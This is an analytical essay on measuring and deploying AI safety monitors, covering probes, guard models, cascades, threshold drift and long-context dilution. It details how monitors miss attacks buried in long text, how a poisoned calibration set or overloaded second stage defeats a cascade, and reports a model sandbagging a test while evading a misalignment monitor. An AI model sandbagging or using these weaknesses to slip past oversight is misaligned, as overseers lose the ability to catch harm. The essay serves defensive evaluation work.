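Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, of which ten are harmful. A monitor catches nine of them and has a false positive rate of 0.05%. It therefore raises about 500 false alarms (0.0005 × 999,990), so only 9 of its roughly 509 flags, or less than 2%, are correct.

In general, if *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *R* is unsafe recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

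share of flags that are correct = *R*·*h* / [*R*·*h* + *F*·(1 − *h*)]

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, 99.9% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, 64% of its flags would be correct. An operator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how common harm is in its own traffic to predict what share of flags will be correct.

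Suppose a lower threshold catches the tenth harmful exchange but raises the false positive rate to 0.5%. The operator gets one more correct flag and about 4,500 more false alarms. That could be a good trade if a flag only leads to a second check, but a very bad one if it blocks the user.

### How a weighted error can hide missed attacks

Kramár and colleagues combined different kinds of error into one number, which they used to choose thresholds and compare detectors. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. Their reported test scores match this formula:

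weighted error = (50·*O* + 5·*M* + 2·*S*) / 57

Here *O* is the average false positive rate on short and long ordinary prompts, *M* is the average miss rate across five kinds of attack, and *S* is the average false positive rate on two sets of harmless security questions.

For the probe that averaged its token scores, *O* was 0.775%, *M* was 58.84% and *S* was 9.81%, which gives a weighted error of 6.18%. The error is fairly low even though the probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, because long attacks are only one of the five kinds. Missing nearly all of them added 1.7 percentage points, about as much as flagging an extra 4% of short ordinary prompts would have.

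The score's scale is also misleading. A monitor that never flagged anything would have *M* = 100% and no false alarms, for a weighted error of 8.8%, so the probe's 6.18% is only a modest improvement on having no monitor. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, under which a monitor that flags nothing scores 1.9%. With that weight, the same kind of probe scored 1.63% while missing every long attack. They raised the weight to 5 because the lower weight led to extremely high miss rates.

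Weighting the false positive rate more heavily than the miss rate makes sense because harmless traffic is so much more common, but ten times the weight may still be too little. In the million-exchange example, missing one of the ten harmful exchanges raises the miss rate by 10 percentage points. With weights of 5 for the miss rate and 50 for the false positive rate, that counts as much as a one-point rise in the false positive rate, or 10,000 false alarms. An operator might accept that many false alarms to catch one more exchange about weapons of mass destruction, but not one about minor hacking.

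A simpler approach is to set a hard limit on false positives and compare detectors' recall within it. Kramár and colleagues sometimes did this, but found the results confusing because a small change in the false positive rate could push a detector across the limit. With any method, operators should also check the error rate on each kind of text separately. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short coding prompts but 6.71% of short, harmless security questions, so refusing every flagged request would block about one in 15 of those questions.

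### Harmful and harmless requests on the same subject

False alarms on security questions suggest that a probe may respond to a request's subject more than its purpose. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested this with 450 matched pairs, each containing a request for harmful help and a request for legitimate help on the same subject. For example, an investigator analysing malware and an attacker deploying it may use many of the same words.

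Schwarz built a probe for each of five language models from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Each probe scored a request by how far its activations lay in the direction from the average ordinary instruction to the average harmful request. Schwarz then set each threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests, with no limit on the false positive rate.

Schwarz measured ranking quality with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The broad test used harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones and harmful requests from the same source as the training data. The main matched test used 70 pairs.

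| Monitored model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Matched harmless requests blocked, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The probes caught 94.3% to 100% of the harmful requests and blocked 68.6% to 98.6% of the harmless ones. At the same thresholds, they blocked at most 3 of the 250 harmless prompts in the broad test, so an operator who ran only that test would have thought the probes were nearly perfect.

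The probes responded to purpose to some extent, scoring the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But a monitor needs a single threshold across all subjects. If the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 for malware but 6 and 5 for lock-picking, a threshold low enough to catch the harmful lock-picking request also blocks the harmless malware request.

Choosing a better threshold didn't solve the problem. When Schwarz set thresholds using some matched pairs and tested them on others, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was still 22.9% to 32.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Other types of probe, trained on the same 200 examples, blocked at most 21.4% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67.1% of the harmful ones.

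Changing the training data helped much more. Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs for three of the models and tested them on pairs left out of training. Their AUROC was 0.980 to 0.995, and the average of their two error rates fell to between 3.6% and 11.4%. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also worked well on two other collections of pairs, with an AUROC of 0.930 to 0.982. The activations therefore contain information that separates these requests, even though the original probes didn't learn to use it from broad training data.

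Some of that information may come from the way the pairs were written. A classifier trained on the matched pairs using only words and two-word phrases reached an AUROC of 0.955. Language models wrote the requests, so the harmful and harmless versions may differ in wording more consistently than real requests do.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who also labelled the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 94.2% of the labels, but no second person checked them. The original probes had far less training data than those in the Gemini study. The results are good evidence that a broad benchmark can hide false alarms on legitimate work, but they don't show how often a well-trained commercial probe would raise them.

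Another of Schwarz's experiments shows why the final test needs different data. Schwarz trained stronger probes on 3,008 requests from 43 categories and set their thresholds on separate validation requests. The probes blocked one of 479 harmless validation requests, but 9 to 18 of the 70 matched harmless requests.

### When to refuse and when to look more closely

A probe with a low threshold can find exchanges that deserve a closer reading, even if it mostly detects dangerous subjects. In the million-exchange example, a guard model or a person would read only 509 exchanges to find nine harmful ones. Refusing all 509 would block about 500 legitimate exchanges.

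A closer reading can also use facts that aren't in the request, and Schwarz suggests verified evidence of the user's role and authorisation. Schwarz warns that a high score alone shouldn't override this evidence. Other safeguards should stay on even when the score is low, because the probe may have missed hazardous content.

An operator should set the threshold for outright refusal high enough to keep false positives tolerable on legitimate work in the same field. It may reasonably tolerate more false positives when screening for help with weapons that could kill thousands of people. It still needs to measure how many legitimate requests it refuses, and it can't do that from ordinary traffic alone.

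### Resetting the threshold after a model update

A threshold can stop working when the developer updates the monitored model, because the probe then receives different activations. Shire and Kim kept probes and thresholds fixed through 16 updates to open models, and tested some of the updates on two datasets. In 18 tests with a 1% target false positive rate, the rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one.

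The false positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the base version of Mistral 7B was replaced with the version trained to follow instructions, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. AUROC depends on the order of the scores and not on the threshold. If an update added 2 to every score, AUROC would stay the same, but many harmless prompts could cross the threshold.

An update can also make a monitor miss more attacks. After a later Mistral update, recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, again with almost no change in AUROC. An operator who checks only AUROC would overlook both problems.

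Large changes occurred in eight of nine tests where the original was a base model, and in three of nine tests in a second group made up mostly of updates to models already trained as assistants. The two groups also used different prompt formats, so the type of update may not explain the difference. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the effect on large commercial models is uncertain.

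After a model update, the operator can reset the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from their scores, without retraining the probe or labelling anything new. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests. The reset doesn't always restore recall. In the Mistral case with the largest rise in false positives, recall was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

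The operator has to protect the stored prompts from tampering. Shire and Kim added ten harmful prompts with very high scores, which made up 1% of a 1,000-prompt set. Because these prompts had the ten highest scores, the new threshold rose above the score of every harmless prompt. The monitor then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold also can't help much if an update damages the probe's ranking. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that the damage depends on the type of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of tests after quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, but in 43% to 54% of tests after various kinds of fine-tuning. Across all the updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of 10 percentage points of recall at a 1% false positive rate. Shire and Kim saw much smaller AUROC losses after fine-tuning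 and couldn't explain the difference.

Duan repaired the damaged probes by learning a mapping from the new model's activations to the old model's, using unlabelled texts that both models had processed. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, or raised it above 0.70, in all 111 cases that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim tried two versions of this method with the old thresholds, one left the false positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13. An operator who repairs a probe this way should measure the false positive rate again and reset the threshold if necessary.

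## Arranging cheap and expensive detectors in stages

A cascade lets an operator run a compute-heavy detector on only a small share of the traffic. A lighter detector checks every text first and passes some on to the heavier one. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to 2001 work by Paul Viola and Michael Jones on finding objects in images, where a light first layer rejected most of the candidates. In a monitor, the order of the detectors affects detection as well as compute, because a text that diverts the first detector may never reach the second.

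### Two rules for escalating

The simpler design has one threshold. Every text that scores above it goes to the second stage, which determines whether the text is flagged. The other design has two thresholds. The first stage flags texts that score above the upper threshold, passes those that score below the lower one, and escalates only the texts in between.

| First-stage score | One threshold | Two thresholds |
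|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear the text | Clear the text |
| Middle | Escalate | Escalate |
| High | Escalate | Flag the text |

If the first stage has one threshold, a false alarm there uses some compute but doesn't block the user, so the operator can set the threshold much lower than would be tolerable if it triggered refusals. But the second stage can't catch harmful texts that the first stage clears. If the first stage catches 97% of harmful texts and the second confirms 94% of those, the cascade catches 0.97 × 0.94, or about 91%.

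Kramár and colleagues' selected probe caught about 97% of requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about 94%. If their misses were independent, a cascade that required both to flag a text would catch about 91%, fewer than either detector alone. An operator would normally reduce this loss by lowering the probe's threshold.

A poor choice of probe does much more damage. If the first stage were the probe that averaged its token scores, at the researchers' threshold, the cascade would catch less than 1% of the same attacks, however good the second stage was. The first stage itself therefore has to resist dilution.

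The two-threshold design can miss fewer harmful texts in the second stage. Suppose the first stage gives 80 of 100 harmful texts a high score, 17 a middle score and 3 a low score. The cascade flags the 80 immediately, and the second stage confirms 94% of the 17, for a total of 96. However, a harmless text with a high score is also flagged without a second check. That may happen often in subjects such as chemistry and computer security, where probes can flag a text for its dangerous topic even when its purpose is harmless.

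In both designs, the first stage's misses are hard to find in live traffic. Suppose ten in every million exchanges are harmful and the first stage misses 3% of them, or about one per 3.3 million exchanges. If the operator sent a random 1% of cleared exchanges to the second stage as a check, the sample would include about one miss for every 330 million exchanges of total traffic. The operator has to test the first stage on known attacks instead, including long ones.

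### What each stage costs

Let *c* be the cost of the first stage as a fraction of the second stage's cost, and *e* the share of traffic that the operator escalates. If all texts are about the same length, the cost of the cascade, relative to running the second stage on everything, is

relative cost = *c* + *e*

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade of two exchange classifiers, which read the prompt and answer together. The developers based the second stage on Claude Haiku 4.5 and used a model about a third of its size and cost for the first. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Relative to running the second stage on all traffic, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10, or about 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that.

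Halving the share of exchanges escalated to 5% would therefore reduce compute only from 0.43 to 0.38. A linear probe saves far more because it uses so little compute that *c* is almost zero.

| Arrangement | Share escalated | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second-stage classifier on everything | 100% | 1.00 |
| Small text classifier first | 10% | 0.43 |
| Probe first, same share escalated | 10% | 0.10 |
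| Probe first, as in the production system | 5.5% | 0.055 |

The last arrangement uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two text classifiers, which matches the saving the developers report. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the total depends almost entirely on the share of cases escalated to the second stage, and halving that share nearly halves the total.

The assumption that escalated texts are of average length could fail, because a first stage that uses the highest token score is more likely to escalate a long text than a short one. If the escalated 5.5% were four times as long as the average text, the second stage would use 22% of the compute needed to run it on every text, instead of 5.5%.

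Staging accounts for only part of the reported savings. The cascade of two text classifiers used 5.4 times less compute than the earlier single exchange classifier, but the newer second-stage classifier alone would have used three times less. Staging therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts 2.3, and rounding in the published figures could explain much of the difference.

### Averaging the probe with the text classifier

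In the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++, a probe checks every exchange as the model writes. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the logits of both detectors:

*z*(final) = 0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier)

Suppose the system flags final scores above zero. If the probe gives a disguised attack a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −0.5, the final score is 1.1 − 0.225 = 0.875. The system flags the attack, although the classifier alone would not have flagged it. If a harmless chemistry question gets 1.5 from the probe and −4 from the classifier, the final score is 0.825 − 1.8 = −0.975, and the user gets an answer.

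The average therefore recovers some attacks that a second stage would miss if it decided alone, but not attacks that the probe scores too low to escalate. The weights also don't directly show how much each detector influences the average. If one detector's logits usually range from −10 to 10 and the other's from −2 to 2, the first will dominate even if the weights are nearly equal.

The developers tested several combinations of detectors on the same recorded attacks, and at the same refusal rate, as the probe alone. Together, the probe and the Haiku-based classifier let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Adding the smaller text classifier to the Haiku-based one helped only modestly, even though it took much more compute than adding the probe. The developers chose the weights using the test data, so the results are slightly optimistic, but equal weights worked nearly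 as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

Averaging helps when detectors make different mistakes. The developers measured how closely two detectors agreed using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how they rank the same exchanges. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did.

The developers trained all these detectors on similar data, so the difference probably comes from what each detector reads and how it works. The text classifier has to interpret an exchange itself, whereas the probe reads activations from the monitored model, which is larger and has to interpret a disguised request well enough to answer it. Consistent with this explanation, Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against attacks written in cipher better than language models did.

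The text classifier can relate different parts of a conversation in ways that a linear probe can't, which may be why it flagged fewer harmless scientific requests. In a cascade, many of the probe's mistakes on such requests lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The recorded attacks can't test this, because nobody designed them to fool the probe. In the opposite-day experiment on Gemma, earlier text reversed a truth classifier's output, which is a reason to doubt that activations are generally safe from manipulation. The red-teaming of the production system is a fairer test, because participants had to get past the probe and the text classifier together.

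### The production system in use

The developers tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored live exchanges without its decisions affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, which implies that the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received.

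| | Single exchange classifier | Two text classifiers in stages | Probe, then probe and classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share escalated | None | About 10% | About 5.5% |
| Compute, relative to the older separate classifiers | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Production refusal rate | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Red-teaming queries | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |

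The production system uses roughly 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. About a factor of three comes from a second-stage classifier that needs less compute, and most of the rest comes from the probe. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

Its refusal rate of 0.05% is higher than those of the two systems just before it, which were 0.038% and 0.036%. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the comparison is with the first published system, which added 0.38 percentage points. The measurements covered different periods and the systems guarded different models, so the detectors may not have caused the small increase. Still, these figures give no evidence that adding the probe reduced refusals. The 0.05% also includes any queries that were harmful, so the false positive rate could be slightly lower.

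The share of exchanges escalated depends on the setting and the traffic. On the recorded attacks, a similar cascade outperformed the Haiku-based classifier with about a hundredth of the compute, which implies that it escalated about 1% of exchanges. The production system escalates 5.5%, which reduces compute about 18-fold compared with running that classifier on every exchange.

A cascade also needs more software than a single detector, and the developers found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks. An operator has to decide, for example, whether to release an answer when the second stage fails to respond. If the software releases it, an attacker who can overload the second stage may not need to fool either detector.

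### Whether the production system is harder to break

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and exploiting it didn't produce detailed enough answers to all eight target questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls the system the most robust of the four it tested.

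The count is too small to establish that. The older system with separate input and output classifiers had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. At the same rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 in 198,000. If each discovery is independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding one or none is

e^−3.7 × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

A system no better than the old one would therefore do this well about 12% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which rests on only 13 discoveries, raises the chance to about 15%. The comparison with the cascade of two text classifiers gives even weaker evidence. At that system's rate, red-teamers would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none nearly half the time.

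Changes to the red-teaming programme make the counts harder to compare. The developers raised the maximum reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight target questions. They found that the samples improved the quality of submissions, so the production system may have faced better attacks than the oldest one did. The raw count would then understate the production system's robustness, but nobody has measured by how much.

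The bounty programme also doesn't represent the strongest attackers. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers, but experts working outside the programme did, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A similar team might break the production system too. There is strong evidence that the probe made the monitor need far less compute, and the recorded attacks suggest that it also improved detection. The red-teaming results are consistent with that improvement but don't confirm it.

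### The Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues used the two-threshold design to combine their selected probe with a prompted Gemini model. It monitors only the input. They first tried a band of equal width on each side of the probe's usual threshold, then let the two thresholds move separately. Their method for choosing the thresholds works as follows:

1. Run the probe and the language model on every validation text, and sort the texts by the probe's score.
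2. Begin with the language model deciding every case.
3. Calculate how much the weighted error would change if the probe cleared the lowest-scoring texts, and how much it would change if the probe flagged the highest-scoring ones.
4. Let the probe take over at whichever end adds less error for each language-model call saved, and continue until the probe decides everything.

This produces several threshold pairs, each with a cost and an error rate, and the operator chooses one that fits the budget. Letting the probe decide more cases doesn't always increase the error rate, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

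An operator whose budget falls between two threshold settings can also switch between them at random. Kramár and colleagues warn that this may be unwise for a security monitor, since an attacker could resend a request until it got the setting more favourable to the attack. Reaching the lowest error never requires random switching, so an operator who mainly wants accuracy can keep the thresholds fixed.

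The best cascade combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. Mixing the two detectors' average error rates can't give a result below 2.04%, so the improvement has to come from sending Flash the cases on which the probe is least reliable and keeping those the probe handles better. The error rose again when the cascade escalated more texts than it did at the best setting.

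Kramár and colleagues put the share of inputs this cascade escalates at 8% in their main results and about 3% in an appendix. Both figures come from test data with many attacks and security questions, so they don't predict how much ordinary traffic an operator would escalate. They also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost.

The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and they overlap for most of the settings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the probe, because training from another 100 random starting points and picking the best result might have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. The researchers used the test results to find the best point on the cost curve, which slightly favours the cascade. The experiment is good evidence that a cascade can approach Flash's accuracy for much less money, but weak evidence that it is more accurate.

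Flash was also a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's written reasoning, which should have helped Pro. An operator should therefore test the second stage on the actual task before paying for a bigger model.

### Screening by topic

According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which cites the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI has used a fast classifier as a first stage to check whether content concerns a high-risk subject such as biology. If it does, a detector that uses more compute judges whether the content is harmful. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for jailbreak attempts.

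A topic is easier to recognise than a purpose, so a topic classifier can be small and still have high recall on openly worded requests. But a classifier for biology escalates students' homework questions along with the dangerous requests. The extra computation is manageable if biology makes up 2% of a service's traffic. Screening for hacking on a coding service would take far more computation if the classifier treated all programming as relevant, because it would escalate most requests.

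Disguised and buried requests are a greater risk. An answer in coded language may look like cooking instead of chemistry. If the classifier assigns one main subject to the whole text, a paragraph about a pathogen inside a long code base may count as programming. An operator can reduce the second risk by classifying short passages separately and escalating the text if any passage concerns a high-risk subject.

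### Monitors in use in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-layer monitor for misalignment, meaning harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring whenever outside users' requests lead Astra to use tools, and says this takes significant compute. The system follows one OpenAI uses internally, which can page people able to stop the model's work.

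OpenAI intends the first layer to have higher recall than the second, as a cascade requires. It tested the first layer on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When Astra was told to sandbag, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer, which didn't see the instruction, flagged almost none of these cases. On a software test, it caught fewer than half of the sandbagging cases, and only 2.1% when Astra was also told to avoid detection.

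This test was unusually hard because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. The results show how much a deployed first layer can miss, though they don't measure how well the monitor detects openly hazardous content. A second layer that receives only flagged cases could not have caught the misses.

OpenAI ran the card's jailbreak tests on Astra without the classifiers it uses in production, so the high refusal rates reflect the model's own training. An operator can't use those rates to estimate how many attacks the monitors would catch.

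Anthropic adjusts its safeguards to the intended users. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that Anthropic used the same basic arrangement for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as in its production study. A probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity risks and sends flagged conversations to a trained language model. The safeguards allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Security professionals can apply to have some of the blocks lifted.

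The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the safety classifiers triggered on 5% of the FrontierBench benchmark, down from 42%, while measures of resistance to attack changed little. Some of that drop may come from the decision to allow more work on source code rather than from better detectors.

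## Measuring how much distraction lowers detection

To measure how much a long document or a second task lowers a monitor's recall, an operator has to test the same harmful passages with and without the distraction and change nothing else. The monitor's overall recall doesn't show the size of this effect.

### A test procedure

The following procedure works for a guard model, a probe or a whole cascade:

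1. Collect harmful passages, along with harmless ones on the same subjects. Keep the passages that the monitor gets wrong, because dropping them would inflate the baseline.
2. Run the monitor on each passage alone.
3. Insert each passage, word for word, into harmless text of several lengths. Place it at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, and try surrounding text on the same topic and on unrelated topics.
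4. Run the monitor on the surrounding text without any passage, to see whether that text causes flags by itself.
5. As a control, repeat each harmful passage until it fills the same lengths.
6. Keep the threshold, the monitor's instructions and the output format the same throughout.
7. Record each result as flagged, cleared or unreadable. Calculate unsafe recall and the false positive rate for each length, position and topic.

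The harmless passages are necessary because a monitor that flagged every long text would have perfect recall. Keeping the threshold fixed shows how the monitor would perform in the working system. If recall falls, the operator can then choose a separate threshold for each length to keep the false positive rate constant, and measure recall again. If recall recovers, the longer texts had mostly shifted the scores. If it doesn't, the monitor has become worse at separating harmful texts from harmless ones.

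Small tests give very rough answers. With 50 harmful passages and a recall of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.14

The true recall could therefore be about 14 points higher or lower. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 385 passages.

Using the same passages in both conditions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a monitor flags 30 of 50 passages presented alone and 22 of 50 placed in long texts, a drop of 16 points. If these were two different sets of 50, the margin of error on the drop would be about 19 points, so chance could explain it. If they were the same 50, and in long texts the monitor missed nine passages it had flagged alone and flagged one it had missed, the margin would be about 12 points.

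### The SafetyNIAH benchmark

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published results for guard models on SafetyNIAH (Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack). They took labelled prompts and answers from 17 safety datasets and placed each at one of five positions in text from English Wikipedia. The benchmark has 30,400 samples, 17,600 of them harmful, at eight lengths from 256 to 32,768 words.

The researchers first removed any Wikipedia excerpt that at least one of several guards marked unsafe. This kept hazardous material out of the surrounding text, but it also removed the harmless excerpts most likely to cause false alarms. Real documents may therefore cause more false alarms than the benchmark does.

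For the control, Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful passage until it filled the whole length. These are the average recall figures:

| Test | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful passage inside harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Harmful passage repeated to full length | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

Both versions gain the same number of words, but the harmful share falls only in the one with added harmless text. Recall fell about a third as much in the control, which suggests that dilution caused most of the loss.

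The control isn't a perfect match, because hundreds of copies give a guard hundreds of chances to detect the harm. Encyclopedia text could also make a harmful passage look like a quotation, which changes its meaning rather than diluting it. Subtracting one drop in detection from the other therefore only roughly estimates the effect of dilution.

Recall also fell as the harmful passage's share of the prompt shrank, from 73.7% where it made up at least half of the text to 31.7% where it made up less than 0.5%. Dilution seems to begin even in short texts, since recall at 256 words was already 9.4 points lower than in the control. The loss compared with running a guard on the passage alone is probably larger than the 50.9-point drop.

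Each length has 2,200 harmful samples, so chance alone should move a guard's recall by only two or three points. But Chen and colleagues sampled passages separately for each length, so the comparison across lengths is less precise than a paired test would be. The longest texts are also far shorter than the million-token prompts in the Gemini probe study.

### Differences between guards

The results behind the averages vary widely. The false positive rates below include unreadable answers to harmless texts, which Chen and colleagues also counted as false alarms.

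| Guard | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False positive rate, 256 words | False positive rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 15.3% | 4.8% |
| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 25.1% | 7.9% | 15.0% |
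| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

WildGuard caught slightly more harmful passages than gpt-oss-safeguard at 256 words, but only 2 of 2,200 at 32,768 words. An operator who tested only short text would have had no reason to prefer gpt-oss-safeguard, which kept working on longer text.

OpenAI's guard writes out its reasoning before the verdict, but two other guards in the test also reason first and did much worse under distraction. Recall fell from 88.4% to 44.5% for GuardReasoner and from 77.2% to 14.6% for NemotronReasoning. OpenAI's guard is the largest of the group, so its size or training may explain its resistance more than its reasoning does.

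As texts grew longer, Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged fewer harmful ones, but it also flagged fewer harmless ones. Part of its lost recall may therefore come from a general shift towards labelling texts "safe", which a lower threshold for long texts could partly reverse. Chen and colleagues didn't report recall at a constant false positive rate, so we don't know how large that part is.

The published account needs two corrections. The main results have 15 entries but cover only 13 models, because Qwen3Guard-Gen and Qwen3Guard-Stream each appear in a strict and a loose setting. The averages of 76.0% and 25.1% use the strict setting for both models, and they fall to 73.1% and 23.0% across all 15 entries.

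The paper also describes the decline as monotonic, meaning that recall falls at every step, but this is true only of the average, not of every guard. NemotronGuardV2's recall recovered from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Recall also rose slightly between 16,384 and 32,768 words for NemotronGuardV3 and Llama Guard 4, by 2.8 and 0.3 points. An operator therefore can't assume that the longest text is the hardest for a given guard.

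### Counting unreadable answers

Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable answer as a miss if the text was harmful and as a false alarm if it was harmless. Real systems don't behave this way, because that would require knowing which texts are harmful. They have to release all texts with unreadable answers, block them all or send them for another check.

WildGuard's results show how much this choice can change the outcome. At 32,768 words, 1,509 of its 3,800 answers (39.71%) were unreadable. It made 689 errors on harmless texts, so at least 820 of the unreadable answers were for harmful texts. Recall would be 0.1% if the operator released every text with an unreadable answer. Blocking them all would raise recall to at least 37%, but the false positive rate could be as high as 43%.

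Unreadable answers don't explain WildGuard's collapse, however. At least 691 of its answers to harmful texts were readable, and only two of those flagged the text.

Unreadable answers could explain much of gpt-oss-safeguard's drop in recall. It gave 247 of them at 32,768 words. If all 247 came from harmful texts, its recall on readable answers would be 77.6% instead of 68.9%, and more than half of the drop would be a formatting problem. Publishing separate unreadable counts for harmful and harmless texts would show how much of the drop they explain.

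### Position, topic and type of text

Guards detected a harmful passage more easily at the beginning or end of a text than in the middle. For prompts, the average gap was 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384. For model answers, only passages at the beginning remained clearly easier to detect. At the greatest prompt length, recall for passages at the end also fell to 31.3%, from 55.5% at half that length. A test that always puts the passage last could therefore be misleading.

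Topic had a smaller effect. Average recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the surrounding text was on a similar subject to the passage. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard's attention on risk.

They also tested six of the guards with other kinds of surrounding text. The Wikipedia row below averages the same six guards' results from the main benchmark.

| Surrounding text | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | Change |
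|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 78.6% | 28.8% | −49.8 points |
| Real conversations with chatbots | 68.7% | 27.3% | −41.3 points |
| Source code | 83.7% | 49.0% | −34.7 points |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | −33.0 points |

Recall fell substantially in every case, so dilution isn't limited to encyclopedia articles. Differences between the rows are harder to interpret because the last three appear to use only 50 harmful passages at each length, which leaves the 14-point margin of error for any single guard near 50% recall. Averaging six guards reduces the uncertainty, but not as much as using 300 separate passages would, because all six classified the same 50.

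The gap between code and conversation at 32,768 words is nearly 22 points. A harmful request may stand out more among lines of code than among other people's requests. An operator should test with text from its own service, since the same guard could perform quite differently on a coding assistant and a general chatbot.

Chen and colleagues also ran the six guards on two sets of published attacks, MSJ and NINJA. The guards caught an average of 73.6% of the 320 MSJ prompts and 65.0% of the 960 NINJA prompts. On MSJ, average recall fell from 93.3% for the group with the shortest prompts to 39.4% for the group with the longest.

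These sets are useful because other researchers designed the attacks, but they can't replace the full procedure. Neither contains harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. All the prompts in both sets come from the same 80 harmful goals, so the results are less certain than results from 960 independent prompts would be.

### Finding harmful sentences in a long list

General-purpose models not trained as guards also lose recall as harmless text accumulates. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on three datasets of social media posts and online comments, covering hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

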